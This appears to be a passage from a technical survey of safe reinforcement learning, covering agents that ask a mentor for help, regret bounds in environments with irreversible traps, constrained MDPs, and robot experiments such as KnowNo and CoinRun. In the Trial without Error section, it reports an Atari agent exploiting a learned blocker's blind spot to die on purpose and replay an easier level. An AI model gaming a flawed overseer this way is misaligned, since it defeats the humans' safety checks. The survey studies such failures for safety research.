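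Suppose there are a million steps, L = 1, and buckets start 1/20,000 wide and split in half after 50 inputs. The adversary's best plan is to find the bucket that contains the mentor's cut-off and keep sending inputs to the side where the agent has the wrong answer. If buckets never split, a million inputs with an extra risk of up to 1/20,000 each could add up to a regret of 50. With splitting, the bucket's width and the extra risk per input both halve after every 50 inputs, so the total extra risk stays below 0.005.

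The agent queries the mentor at most 100,000 times, or on 10% of steps. If the mentor has a 99% chance of survival, the agent has at least a 98% chance, with no constants left out of the bound. This is better than the 86% that the Hedge-based algorithm guarantees for the same class, and it does not require smooth inputs. However, this algorithm works only in one dimension, and it needs the coordinates of each input, not just the distances.

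In ordinary online learning, no algorithm can learn a cut-off against such an adversary, because the adversary can force mistakes forever. Here, it can force only a limited number of mistakes before the bucket around the cut-off splits. Each split confines later mistakes to a narrower stretch around the cut-off, where local generalization makes the wrong action almost as safe as the right one.

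## Earning reward in a world with traps and unlimited states

The agent in the previous section has no task beyond survival, and its regret may stay at zero even after it has turned onto the icy pass. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* left open whether an agent can keep both its regret and its number of queries sublinear in a harder setting, an MDP with traps in which it gets one attempt and no resets.

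In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026), Plaut and colleagues proved that agents that ask a mentor for help can earn reward in a world with traps and unlimited states. Regret in this paper compares the total rewards of the agent and the mentor on separate paths from the same start. If the agent takes an icy pass while its mentor takes the valley road, any reward the agent loses through that choice counts toward its regret for the rest of the run.

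The proof consists of three reductions. Each one converts an algorithm for one problem into a solution to a harder problem, so a better algorithm for the first problem would also improve the final result.

### Learning from a sample of the mentor's answers

In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct action after every step. The first reduction turns any such learner into one that sees the correct action only when it asks. On each of T steps, the new learner queries the mentor with probability k/T, so it makes k queries on average. It passes only the queried steps to the original learner.

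If the original learner makes at most R(k) mistakes in k steps, the new learner makes on average at most (T/k)·R(k) mistakes in T steps. The new learner chooses its action without knowing whether it will query, so it makes mistakes at the same rate on queried steps as on the rest, and queried steps are a fraction k/T of all steps.

For example, a learner with a list of 10,000 policies makes at most 13 mistakes if it sees every answer. If it asks on about 3.2% of a million steps, it makes at most about 411 mistakes.

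The new algorithm needs fewer queries for the same limit on mistakes. If the agent queries with probability p on each step, the earlier analysis bounded the number of mistakes in proportion to 1/p², while the new one bounds it in proportion to 1/p. Ignoring constants and logarithms, keeping mistakes down to 100 now requires queries on 1% of steps instead of 10%.

The lower regret depends on realizability. Without it, standard learners have regret of about √k over k steps, which Plaut and colleagues explain would be too high for their final theorem.

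### Asking in unfamiliar states

The second reduction adds the distance check from the previous section to any learner of this kind, and ε now stands for the distance threshold.

The agent sometimes overrules the learner, which could invalidate the bound on the learner's mistakes. To prevent this, the agent gives the learner a simulated history containing the actions the learner proposed, whether or not the agent took them. The bound therefore still holds, and the total extra risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes.

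### Why the third step leaves the algorithm unchanged

The remaining task is to show that this agent also earns reward. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025), an early version of the paper, points out that a car could stay safe by never moving. Everyday safety is therefore not enough. But the guarantee from the second reduction is much stronger, because it holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization.

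The proof splits regret into two parts by asking what the mentor's actions would have earned in the agent's states:

- State-based regret is the reward the mentor earns in its own states minus what its actions would earn in the agent's states.
- Action-based regret is what the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states minus what the agent's own actions earn there.

The two parts add up to the total regret because the middle quantity cancels. On the icy pass, the agent may drive exactly as its mentor would, so its action-based regret is zero from then on. Its state-based regret is still large because the mentor is down in the valley.

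Action-based regret is the easier part to bound. If the reward function satisfies local generalization, it can serve as the payoff, and the guarantee from the second reduction applies. Even if it doesn't, each wrong action loses at most 1 in reward, so action-based regret is at most the number of mistakes.

For state-based regret, the payoff of an action is the probability that the next state lies in a chosen set X, which can be any set of states, such as all states off the icy pass. This is also a valid payoff if the transition probabilities satisfy local generalization. The guarantee then limits the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the mentor's action leads into X minus the probability that the agent's action does. X can be different at each step.

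Because the agent never observes payoffs or rewards, a mathematician can fix the algorithm, choose the most unfavourable sets afterwards, and still use the same bound. Let R be the bound on total extra risk. At every step, the probability that the agent is in any given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most R. This costs at most R in reward per step, or TR altogether. Action-based regret adds at most another R, for a total of

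(T + 1)·R.

Since R goes to zero as the horizon T grows, this total is sublinear in T. The proof only reinterprets the algorithm's existing guarantee, so the algorithm needs no change.

In one dimension with a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 32 mistakes, each with an extra risk of 0.001, so R is about 0.032. The agent loses at most 32 units of reward from the mistakes themselves and up to 32,000 from the possibility of ending up in worse states, so almost all of the regret bound comes from lasting consequences.

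The parked car fails this test because one possible payoff is the probability of being further along the road at the next step. "Avoiding catastrophe" now means staying close to the mentor in every respect that could matter later. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge in the early version that their definition is debatable and say they use it mainly as a mathematical tool.

It also makes local generalization more demanding. If the agent uses the mentor's action from state s′ in state s, the distribution of its next state may change by at most L‖s − s′‖ in total variation distance. Suppose one action moves a robot exactly 1 cm and another moves it exactly 2 cm. The positions are close, but the two distributions share no outcome, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. If L is 1, the mentor cannot choose different actions in any two states less than one unit apart. Noise in the robot's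 movements would make the condition easier to meet, as would an encoding that places states where the mentor acts differently further apart.

### The theorem and its price

The final theorem assumes that:

- the mentor always takes the same action in the same state, and the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's;
- this class has a finite Littlestone dimension d, or a finite VC dimension d with σ-smooth states;
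- the transition probabilities satisfy local generalization;
- the agent observes the whole state, a list of n numbers, and can compute distances between states exactly;
- there are two actions, or finitely many if the agent runs one copy of the learner for each.

With k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), the expected regret is then at most of order

L·T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))·(d log T + 1/σ),

and the expected number of queries is at most of order

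T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))·(d + 1/σ + Dⁿ).

Dⁿ is the expected nth power of the greatest distance between any two states the agent visits. Under the Littlestone condition, the terms with 1/σ disappear. The reward function doesn't have to satisfy local generalization. The mentor's actions may have zero payoff, which the previous section's survival theorem excluded.

The table compares these rates with those of the earlier algorithm over a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. The early version of the paper applied the third reduction to that algorithm.

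| Dimensions n | Steps with a query, earlier | Steps with a query, new | Regret per step, earlier | Regret per step, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 97% | 93% | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The new algorithm asks less often but has a somewhat weaker regret bound. In ten dimensions, the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to 10% after 10²² steps instead of 10⁴². Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that for large n the bounds are barely sublinear and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

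The constants in the regret bound matter even in one dimension. For single cut-offs on a line, with L = 1 and σ = 0.5, the constants from the proof give a bound of about 0.88 per step after a million steps, when the most anyone can earn is 1. After a trillion steps, the bound is about 0.05. Reducing the distance threshold from 0.001 to 0.0001 would lower the bound at a million steps to about 0.09 and raise the limit on queries only from 3.4% of steps to 4.2%. The agent would still have to keep weights for up to 41 million policies.

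The "irreversible dynamics" in the title must also satisfy the smoothness condition if the policy class has finite VC dimension but not finite Littlestone dimension. In that case, no action may lead to one particular state with certainty, so a trap has to be a region in which the next state remains spread out. The two-world problem violates this condition because its transitions are deterministic, but it doesn't need the condition, since a class with only a few policies has finite Littlestone dimension.

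The abstract calls the environment unbounded, and the theorem allows infinitely many states, but the factor Dⁿ means the agent can't travel too far. A robot that keeps driving into new territory never comes near a stored state, so it asks for help at every step. It can stop asking only if it stays in places that resemble those it has seen.

The agent must again know the horizon T. Plaut and colleagues say that the doubling workaround from the previous section removes this requirement for the first two reductions. In a world with traps, though, it would not work for the third, because a trap entered during the first run permanently reduces the agent's reward. In one dimension, with a first run of a million steps, the total extra risk over all the runs is about 0.2, ignoring constants and logarithms. The third reduction would then allow a loss of 0.2 per step however long the agent runs.

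### Whether the number of dimensions has to matter

Plaut and colleagues trace the exponent to the number of queries needed to cover an n-dimensional space, but do not prove a matching lower bound. The impossibility theorem from the previous section does not provide one either, because it allows the mentor's policy to become more complex as the horizon grows.

The exponent is slightly larger than necessary. The second reduction works for any k and ε, and setting k = T^(2n/(2n+1)) and ε = T^(−2/(2n+1)) makes both the queries and the regret grow as T^(2n/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithms. In one dimension with a million steps, the agent asks for help on about 1% of steps instead of 3%, and its regret per step is 0.01 instead of 0.03. In ten dimensions, the share of steps on which it asks falls only from 53% to 52%.

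For some policy classes, the limit on how often the agent asks does not depend on the number of dimensions. If the mentor follows one of 10,000 listed policies, an agent using the enumeration algorithm from the KWIK section asks at most 9,999 times and always takes the action the mentor would take.

With infinite classes, however, some dependence is unavoidable. The previous section's example of a single exceptional interval extends to n dimensions by dividing the space into N equal boxes. The mentor takes action 1 in one randomly chosen box and action 0 everywhere else. States are uniformly random until the agent falls into a trap region, and the wrong action increases the risk of falling in. An agent that asks in fewer than half the boxes misses the exceptional one at least half the time. When it does, about T/N steps land in that box, and local generalization allows an extra risk of order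 L·N^(−1/n) on each. If N grows more slowly than T^(n/(n+1)), the total risk grows without limit, and the agent almost certainly ends up in the trap early in a long run.

Sublinear regret therefore requires at least on the order of T^(n/(n+1)) queries for such a class. This exponent is 0.5 in one dimension and 0.91 in ten, compared with 0.75 and 0.95 in the theorem. So a better algorithm might save many queries in one dimension, but saving many in ten would require more information about the mentor or the world.

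### Asking for trial runs instead of actions

Maillard and colleagues had already studied MDPs with traps in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*. Their learner works in a finite MDP and requests rollouts, trial runs of a policy it specifies, instead of asking what a mentor would do.

Maillard and colleagues prove that, in a large class of MDPs with several regions that the learner can't leave, their algorithm has what they call active regret of order √T and uses a number of rollout steps of order log T. Ignoring constants, a million steps would give a regret of 1,000 and include about 14 rollout steps. They also report that the algorithm outperformed R-MAX and UCRL, another standard exploration algorithm, on small grid worlds.

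These rates are far better than those in the table, but they leave out a factor that depends on the MDP. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* explains that the full bounds contain a parameter, γ*, which roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both the regret and the number of rollouts become linear in T. The new theorem has no such parameter, so its rates hold even when one action loses all future reward.

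The two kinds of help also suit different situations. A rollout requires no expertise from the helper, but it does require a safe way to run a possibly fatal policy, such as an accurate simulator. A surgeon can tell an agent where to cut but can't test the agent's plan on the patient first.

Plaut and colleagues call their theorem the first to guarantee sublinear regret in general MDPs with traps. They argue that Kosoy's earlier result, for finitely many states and hypotheses, does not qualify because it describes how regret depends on the discount factor, not how it changes over time. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because both agents must know their horizon in advance and both guarantees improve only when a designer chooses a longer one. The more important advance is that the new agent can handle infinitely many states and policies without computing a posterior.

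### What the agent must know about its mentor

The agent has to know a class that contains the mentor's policy. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption standard but limiting and leave relaxing it to future work. Even a small violation could be serious. If the best policy in the class differs from the mentor's on 1% of a million steps, the bound on mistakes in the cut-off example rises from about 880 to nearly 17,000. The distance check still limits the extra risk of each mistake to 0.001, but the bound on their total rises to 17, which is too high to guarantee anything. Reducing the threshold would help in one dimension, but in ten dimensions it would require far too many queries.

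The mentor must also follow one fixed policy. A real mentor gets tired, learns from experience or goes off duty and hands over to a colleague. The first reduction allows for such changes, because it lets an adversary choose the correct action at every step. But the second reduction reuses old answers, which might no longer match what the mentor would do. The paper proposes no remedy. Designers could expand the state to include whatever influences the mentor, such as the time of day or the name of the doctor on duty. But each addition would increase the number of dimensions and therefore the number of queries.

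Finally, the theorem guarantees only mentor-level performance. Plaut and colleagues present comparison with a mentor as more general than the usual comparison with an optimal policy, since the mentor may be optimal. But if the mentor is mediocre, the agent cannot find out, because it never uses rewards. It cannot distinguish two tasks with opposite goals if the mentor acts the same way in both. Kosoy's agent, by contrast, knows the rewards and can surpass a mediocre mentor.

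The paper does not propose a way to surpass the mentor, but one of its suggestions for future work would give the agent a second source of information. Unlike in the present model, the agent could learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person who survives serious food poisoning may become more careful about food.

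## Agents with a safe default action instead of a mentor

An agent that can learn from bad but survivable experiences may not need a mentor if it has a safe action to take when unsure. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a simple case. At each of T steps, the agent observes an input x (a list of n numbers) and either abstains or commits. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Committing means following an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but may be arbitrarily negative. For example, a delivery drone can stay on the ground or fly with an autopilot that works well in calm weather but may fail in a storm.

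The origin represents the most familiar input, where committing has a positive expected reward. That reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so the agent's expected loss from committing at distance d is less than Ld. This limit resembles local generalization, but it applies to the policy's rewards rather than a mentor's actions.

Regret compares the agent with one that picks the better action for every input. The agent learns about the policy only by committing to it. For example, a drone that stays on the ground gets no evidence about whether it could have flown.

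### Too reckless and too far away

Standard bandit algorithms start by trying every action. Liaw and Plaut prove that this can cost infinite expected regret here. Suppose committing earns 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the input's distance from the origin. An agent that commits on its first step, whatever the input, has an expected regret of at least

L·E‖x‖ − 1,

because abstaining would have earned 0. This is infinite if the average distance E‖x‖ is infinite, as it is for the Cauchy distribution, even though half of that distribution's inputs lie within a distance of 1. Abstaining for a fixed number of steps first, or committing only with some fixed probability, doesn't help. The agent has to look at how unfamiliar the input is before it experiments.

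Caution is not always enough, however. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the origin, and a fair coin flip has decided which of two worlds the agent is in. In the bad world, committing earns 1 − L‖x‖, which is 1 − LT for these inputs. In the good world, it always earns 1. The worlds agree at the origin, so the agent can't tell them apart from what it knows about familiar inputs, or by abstaining.

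If the agent ever commits, it has a one-half chance of being in the bad world, where it loses LT − 1, so its expected loss is at least (LT − 1)/2. If it never commits, it has a one-half chance of being in the good world, where it misses a reward of 1 at every step, so its expected loss is T/2. Both losses are linear in T, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in both worlds. This is the opening section's two-world argument with a safe action added.

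### Experimenting where mistakes are affordable

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains on every input farther than ln T from the origin. It divides the trusted region within that distance into cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)) and tracks the average reward from its commitments in each cube. When an input falls in a cube, the algorithm commits unless that cube's average reward, plus a margin for noise and for variation within the cube, is below zero.

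In one dimension with a million steps, the region extends 13.8 units in each direction, and the agent divides it into nearly 2,800 intervals of width 0.01. If L = 1, the expected loss from any commitment there is at most about 14. Within those limits, the agent is optimistic about the policy, much as R-MAX is, and stops using it only after seeing evidence of harm.

The agent detects serious harm quickly. The number of commitments it needs to reject a cube is roughly proportional to 1/μ², where μ is the average loss from committing there. A cube with an average loss of 5 therefore takes about a hundredth as many trials to reject as one with an average loss of 0.5, though always at least one. The agent may never reject a cube whose average loss is close to zero, but each mistake there does little harm.

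For independent inputs from one fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²)·T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T·P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term covers experiments inside the region, and the second covers rewards the agent misses by abstaining outside it. Both are sublinear, because the region eventually includes almost all inputs from any fixed distribution. The impossibility theorem escapes this by moving the inputs further away as T grows.

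"Eventually" may be a long time. If every input lies at distance 20, the agent ignores them all until its horizon exceeds about 485 million steps. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T. If L + σ² = 1 and we ignore constants, the first term alone exceeds T until T is about 24 million in one dimension and 10²⁰ in two.

The results of Liaw and Plaut's simulations, which ran for up to 500,000 steps in one dimension, look much better than the bound. They drew each input x from a Gaussian or a Cauchy distribution, and the reward for committing was either 1 everywhere or 1 − |x|. The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations. A standard bandit algorithm did well in three but failed badly with Cauchy inputs and a reward of 1 − |x|, where it experimented on extremely distant inputs. They offer these runs as illustrations, and they found no other risk-sensitive algorithm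 that would have made a fair comparison.

The model also defines catastrophe in an unusual way. Losing T in one step ruins a run of T steps, but the agent could make up for any particular loss in a long enough run. This agent therefore becomes bolder as its horizon grows, experimenting twice as far from the origin at a trillion steps as at a million. The agent that measured its distance from the mentor's earlier answers became more careful with a longer horizon, which seems more appropriate when the loss is somebody's life. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this limitation and suggest studying inescapable traps instead.

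The algorithm must also be given the horizon, the noise level and L, although restarting with doubled horizons removes the need to specify the horizon. It also needs a safe default action, which a drone has on the ground but not in the air.

### A baseline with room to spare

In a larger body of work, the safe default is a whole policy. This work uses constrained MDPs, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay below a limit. The agent starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a known amount, called the slack. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) justifies assuming such a baseline by noting that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint.

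Slack between the baseline's cost and the limit lets an agent experiment before it knows anything. Suppose an episode costs at most 1, the limit is 0.1 and the baseline costs 0.05. The agent could run an unknown policy in a randomly chosen 5% of episodes, and its expected cost would still be at most 0.0975. This works only because costs have a maximum. Liaw and Plaut's model has no such maximum, so the agent has to rely on distance instead.

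Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, use slack more carefully. Their agent runs the baseline until a pessimistic estimate of the baseline's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. From then on, the agent runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. With high probability, it never runs a policy that breaks the limit, and its regret over K episodes is of order √K divided by the slack. If the agent knows only that a safe policy exists and what its cost is, their method keeps the total excess cost below a constant, but not at zero.

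Regret grows linearly during the initial baseline phase. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, shorten this phase and improve the best earlier regret bound by a factor of the square root of the number of states. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, run the baseline only when the agent is not yet confident that the baseline is safe. In a bandit version of the problem, they prove that the number of such runs grows as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The runs stop because each one gives the agent data about the baseline, whereas abstaining in Liaw and Plaut's model gives it no data.

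Small slack makes learning slow. Kitamura and colleagues cite a lower bound on regret for bandits that includes a term of order 1/ξ², where ξ is the slack, so halving the slack quadruples that term. Whether the √K term must also be multiplied by 1/ξ is an open question. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) compares two targets for the final policy. If the policy may exceed the limit by up to ε, the agent needs about SAH³/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best reward, where S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode. If the policy must stay within the limit, the number rises to about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the slack of the safest policy. For ten-step episodes and a slack of 0.1, that is 10,000 times as many episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even with the stricter target, the agent may exceed the limit while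 learning.

"Zero violation" can also still allow crashes, because the limit applies to expected cost. If an episode costs 1 when the robot crashes and 0 otherwise, a limit of 0.01 permits about ten crashes in a thousand episodes. A designer could lower the limit to one in a million, but then the slack ζ could be no larger than that, and a bound proportional to 1/ζ² would be at least 10¹² times its value at ζ = 1.

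### Checking that the fallback will still work

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) extends this approach to continuous states and actions with an algorithm called SOOPER. SOOPER falls back on a cautious policy that engineers might train in a simulator or on recorded data.

Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then handing control to the fallback for the rest of the episode. If the total is below the limit d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the fallback acts. For example, if the limit is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 6, it may take an action when the estimate is 3, but not when it is 5. The estimate includes a penalty wherever the agent's model of the world is uncertain, which raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions.

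The agent takes its own action only if its model predicts that the fallback could still finish the episode within the limit. Golden Handcuffs has no such check before a mentor takes over.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode satisfies the limit on expected cost. They assume that the dynamics are smooth, with known constants, and that the true dynamics always stay within the model's error bands. They also assume that from every state the fallback's expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. The fallback must therefore meet this condition even in states it would never have reached itself, much like Kosoy's sane mentor.

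To improve on the fallback, the agent practises in its learned model. Each practice run ends when the fallback would take over, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned. The agent learns to keep control whenever it can safely do better than the fallback. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that will make more actions acceptable.

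Over N episodes, the regret against the best safe policy is at most of order Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ measures how much the observations could reveal about the dynamics. This bound is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7), which requires fairly simple dynamics. The theorem also relies on resets after each episode. Wendl and colleagues leave to future work learning in a single unbroken run and limiting the probability of reaching particular dangerous states.

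### Evidence that comes too late

SOOPER's regret bound depends on safe behaviour continuing to produce useful data. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, studies when this happens. The controller must keep the probability of any safety violation below a small number η in every world it initially considers possible. Saligrama measures regret against an oracle that knows the true world and only has to be safe in that one.

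Saligrama defines commitment as the first action that would leave no safe continuation if some alternative world were the true one. The evidence justifying this action must be gathered beforehand, because the observation it produces comes too late. The relevant quantity is therefore precommitment information, the largest KL divergence between the two worlds' records that a safe controller can build up before committing.

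The main theorem turns a shortage of this information into regret. Let G be the reward available only through commitment, I the precommitment information in nats, and α the highest probability with which a safe controller may commit if the alternative is true. Apart from a small correction, the regret in the world where commitment would pay is at least

G·(½e^(−I) − α).

Saligrama illustrates this with a device that may be healthy or worn. In each round, the controller chooses a command u between 0 and 1 and earns u. On a healthy device, commands do no harm. On a worn device, each command uses up u² of a thermal reserve of 2, and overdrawing the reserve is a violation. A noisy sensor reads 0 on average on a healthy device and u on average on a worn one.

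Over a million rounds, an oracle with a healthy device earns a million. A controller that stays within the worn device's reserve can earn at most √(2 × 10⁶), or about 1,414. With sensor noise of variance 1, it can collect at most one nat of evidence before it leaves that reserve, but if η is 1/T², or 10⁻¹², it needs about 27.6 nats to be confident enough. Smaller commands don't help, because the evidence and the damage are both proportional to u².

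The formula above then gives a loss of at least 18% of G. A sharper version of the theorem implies that, even if the device is healthy, a safe controller can leave the reserve with a probability of at most about 4%, so it loses at least 95% of what the oracle earns.

This loss can be avoided by changing the device, but not by changing the learning algorithm. If the reserve refills by 0.01 per round, the controller can collect enough evidence in about 5,300 rounds. A sensor that measures the reserve directly also works. After one full command, the reserves of the healthy and worn devices differ by 1. Each later reading then adds half a nat of evidence without further risk, so about 55 readings are enough.

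In another example, the controller gets enough evidence for a partial improvement. One of eight components is faulty, and the controller has 36 safe rounds to inspect them one at a time. In simulations, it narrowed the suspects to 3.6 components on average and closed 28% of the gap between treating all eight as faulty and knowing which one was.

Saligrama also proves a positive result for cases where the controller can repeat safe experiments. A car repeatedly approaches a wall with brakes of unknown strength. It starts slowly enough for the weakest plausible brakes, measures its deceleration at each stop, and raises its speed only as far as a lower confidence limit on the brakes' strength allows. Its regret over T approaches is of order √(T log T). The car needs the confidence limit because, if it relied on its best estimate, it would go too fast on the next approach with probability one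 half, however many stops it had made, though the excess speed would shrink with more stops.

This theorem requires one fixed unknown number, a known safe direction in which to err, and a return to the same starting point after each experiment. Even with plentiful precommitment information, the controller may fail, because it may be unable to use that information without leaving the safe region.

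### What a mentor's answer adds

A mentor can answer in the situation where the agent doesn't know what to do. In Liaw and Plaut's two worlds, as in those from the opening section, one answer from a mentor who knows which action is safe is enough for the agent to achieve zero regret. Abstaining in these worlds teaches the agent nothing, even if it abstains repeatedly.

A mentor can also help with the thermal reserve, because asking a question uses none of it. Suppose six technicians inspect the device, each is right 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All six would declare a worn device healthy only once in 10¹² inspections, which meets the required η. All six would clear a healthy device 94% of the time. Asking one technician six times would be much less useful, because the same person may well repeat the same mistake.

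An agent that only follows its mentor also copies the mentor's needless caution, such as staying on the ground in every light wind. Liaw and Plaut's agent would try flying in light wind and learn that it is safe, as long as light wind lies inside its trusted region.

Liaw and Plaut do without a mentor mainly for practical reasons. As more AI systems are deployed, it may be impossible to give each one a human supervisor, and even when help is coming, an agent may have to act safely until it arrives. For example, a drone on the ground can wait for an answer about the weather, and it may also learn from the answer what to do the next time the wind picks up.

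## Tests with trained networks, robots and language models

In the theorems, the agent has a reliable sign of its own ignorance, such as disagreement among its surviving hypotheses or a large distance to the nearest remembered case. A trained neural network has no such sign built in, and it scores the possible actions however unfamiliar the input is. Engineers therefore need a substitute, such as treating evenly spread scores as doubt, and must test experimentally whether it works.

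### A human who blocks and a network that takes over

In an early study, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human decided when to intervene as an agent learned Atari video games from scratch. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the human substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four hours, a neural network called the blocker, trained on the human's decisions, permanently replaced the human.

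Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the team chose one event in each game to treat as a catastrophe: moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. The agent caused more than ten thousand of these events in each game without oversight. Oversight prevented all of them in Pong and Space Invaders and reduced deaths in Road Runner from about 5,000 to 100 per million frames.

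An agent trained with penalties but without blocking never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the network forgot what it had learned. As it kept training, its probability of taking a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. This network violated the theorems' assumption that an agent keeps what its mentor has taught it.

In Road Runner, the agent scored more points on the first level than on the second, and it could repeat the first by dying at the right moment. After 16 million frames, it learned that an early version of the blocker missed the danger in the top right corner of the screen, and it went there to die. Like the silent teacher that Cohen and colleagues trained, it exploited an error in a learned imitation of people. A distance check might have brought the human back when the agent reached such an unusual position, but the blocker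 had no rule for doing so.

Saunders and colleagues also estimated the human labour by multiplying the time per frame by the number of frames per attempted catastrophe and the number of attempts needed to train the blocker. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. But an agent that had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone would try to enter it only about once in 100,000 frames, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, they estimated at least a year. They suggested letting the human rest while the agent is in familiar situations, but the rule for calling the human back would then have to detect every new danger.

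*UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that recent robotics systems generally still rely on a human operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. Its design gives these tasks to a second agent that learns alongside the one controlling the robot, and a human can take over as a fallback.

### How past cases set a robot's rate of asking

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, let a robot decide when to ask by comparing its confidence with its record on past cases. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The method, called KnowNo, works as follows:

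1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the robot adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model's probability for each option is that option's score.
2. Before deployment, engineers collect 400 cases and mark the correct option in each. They record the score the model gave to that option.
3. They choose a target success rate, such as 85%, rank the 400 recorded scores from highest to lowest, and take the 341st as the threshold.
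4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option that scores at least as high as the threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

If the threshold is 0.2 and the plastic and metal bowls score 0.5 and 0.3, the robot asks. If the plastic bowl scores 0.9, the robot goes ahead.

This method applies conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to give a guarantee about new cases. If a new case comes from the same source as the 400, the score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It therefore reaches the threshold with probability at least 341/401, just over 85%. When it does, the robot either carries out the correct option or offers it to the person. In practice, Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly lower, so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence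 for the particular 400 cases they collected.

The guarantee does not require the model's scores to be accurate. If a model often gives the correct option a low score, calibration sets a low threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks for help more often. The designer chooses the success rate, and calibration then determines how often the robot asks. In tests with a kitchen robot and a target of 85%, the robot using the language model PaLM-2L reached a correct plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. With GPT-3.5 it also reached 87%, but asked in 86% of cases. Without help, PaLM-2L chose correctly 62% of the time.

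For tasks with several steps, engineers record the lowest score that any correct step received in each past case. With a target of 75%, a robot arm sorting toy food planned correctly in 76% of trials. It asked for help on 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. The robot does not learn from the answers, so these rates do not fall with experience, whereas the theorems require the share of queries to go to zero.

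The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, and that the person always answers correctly. It also assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene accurately and that the robot can carry out its plans. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, although 87% of its plans were correct.

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, whereas the theorems of Li and colleagues and Plaut and colleagues allow an adversary to choose them. A robot calibrated in a kitchen with only plastic bowls has no guarantee once someone buys a metal one. Even if nothing changes, the guarantee applies only to the average over cases. If metal bowls appear in 5% of cases, the robot could get every one of those wrong and still meet its target of 85%.

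With 400 labelled cases, the method cannot certify a failure rate below 1 in 401 unless the robot keeps every option. Certifying a rate of one in a million would require about a million labelled cases. Ren and colleagues needed an hour and a half to label 400 single-step cases, so labelling a million at that pace would take 3,750 hours.

*CoFineLLM* (2025), which trains a language model for use with this kind of calibration, keeps the method's central assumption that calibration cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, state that such safety guarantees fail once conditions change. Their planner combines a generative model with a form of conformal prediction that allows for differences between that model and reality. In simulation, it remained safe under several kinds of change.

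### Asking after the mistake

An agent most needs to recognise its ignorance when conditions change. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test, it could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running right, because it had learned a wrong goal that fit everything it had seen in training.

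A KWIK learner with both goals on its list of possible goals would have output "I don't know" as soon as they required different actions. The trained network had to rely on rougher signs of uncertainty. The team tried five, including a low probability for the network's most probable action and a wide spread of probabilities over all actions. When the chosen sign crossed a threshold, a second network, trained with the coin in random places, supplied the action.

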